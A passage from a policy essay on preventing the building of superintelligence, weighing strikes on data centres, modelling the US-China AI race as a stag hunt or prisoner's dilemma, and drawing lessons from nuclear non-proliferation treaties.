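Against a small country without nuclear weapons or powerful allies, *w* might be one in 1,000, and the strike would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. Against a nuclear power, *w* might be 10%, and the reduction would have to be more than 1.25 percentage points. These figures are guesses, and they leave out the people the bombs themselves would kill.

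A strike may also achieve less than it seems to. In 1981 Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq, and the Security Council condemned the attack. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq's leaders then committed far more to a nuclear weapons programme and hid it. A country whose data centre was bombed could build the next one inside a mountain. If so, *e* is smaller than a planner would hope, and inspectors would lose sight of the work.

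Strikes are most useful against the countries least likely to build superintelligence, because hardly anyone would bomb a data centre in China or the United States to enforce a treaty. Those two countries would have to hold back mainly by choice.

### Is the race a stag hunt?

Whether the United States and China would hold back depends on what each wants most. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint as long as the other does too. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If a hunter doubts that the others will stay, he will leave to chase a hare.

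The table gives invented values for the United States. China's would be the mirror image.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| America races, China holds back | 12 | 7 |
| Both race | 5 | 5 |
| America holds back, China races | 2 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, America gets 12 instead of 10 by racing if China holds back, and 5 instead of 2 if China races. Promises are useless there unless someone can punish the side that breaks them. In the stag hunt, America prefers 10 to 7 and would keep its promise if it trusted China to do the same. Let *q* be the chance that China holds back. Then America should hold back too if

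10*q* + 2(1 − *q*) > 7*q* + 5(1 − *q*),

which is true when *q* is above one half. Inspections could make the difference by raising *q*, and neither side would have to threaten war. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on Plan A, describes the deal in much this way: both countries get time to make their systems safe without worrying that the other is racing ahead.

Which game the countries are playing depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose winning the race is worth 12 to a country that survives and nothing to one that does not, and let *p* be the chance that the winner's AI kills everyone. Racing against a country that holds back is then worth 12(1 − *p*), which is less than the 10 from both holding back if *p* is above one in six. Yudkowsky thinks *p* is close to one, so for him nobody can win the race. A president who thinks *p* is 2% faces a prisoner's dilemma. Evidence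 that convinces both governments of the danger could therefore do more for an agreement than any threat, but if the evidence suggests the danger is small, the agreement will be hard to keep.

Both sides in a stag hunt gain by cooperating, but they can still fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared interest doesn't by itself produce a bargain that each side has reason to keep. The two governments would still have to decide who keeps the technological lead, who sets the limits and who inspects military sites. Alexander expects China to like Plan A because China is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Friedman thinks the concessions that would attract China are the ones America would find hardest to accept. This is a serious problem, but diplomats have settled disputes over terms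 before, in arms treaties between enemies.

### The nuclear precedent

The history of nuclear weapons is good evidence against the claim that only a police state could control a dangerous technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and has about 190 members, and its inspectors watch more than 700 facilities with cameras, seals and visits. Most countries that could build a bomb have chosen not to. No world government was needed to stop them, and the treaty has not put their citizens under surveillance.

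The nuclear record is less reassuring as evidence that a ban on superintelligence would hold. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea all built bombs after 1970, though South Africa later gave its weapons up. The world survived because a country can own a bomb for decades without using it, but Scher and colleagues say that superintelligence must not be built even once.

Four failures in 56 years is an average of one every 14 years. If a ban on superintelligence failed at random at the same rate, its chance of lasting *t* years would be e^(−*t*/14). That gives a 37% chance of lasting 14 years, about as long as Plan A needs to reach 2040, and a 3% chance of lasting 50. The comparison is rough. Superintelligence may be much harder to build than a bomb, and the great powers might try harder to prevent it. But building an AI of a given capability gets several times cheaper every year, unlike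 enriching uranium, which would make a ban harder to maintain.

Arms agreements also end. Alexander notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and that the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme barely lasted two years. He takes this as a reason to use the time an agreement provides rather than hope it lasts forever.

The nuclear treaty rests on a bargain as well as on inspections. Countries without the bomb gave up the right to build one in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. Many of these countries complain that the nuclear powers have not kept that promise. An AI treaty could offer its members chips and access to existing models, as both designs do. But in the draft treaty the United States and China start with all the votes, and in Plan A other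 countries can observe but have little voting power. A country that gets a real say in the limits has more reason to join. Once it joins, inspectors can visit its data centres, and nobody needs to consider bombing them.
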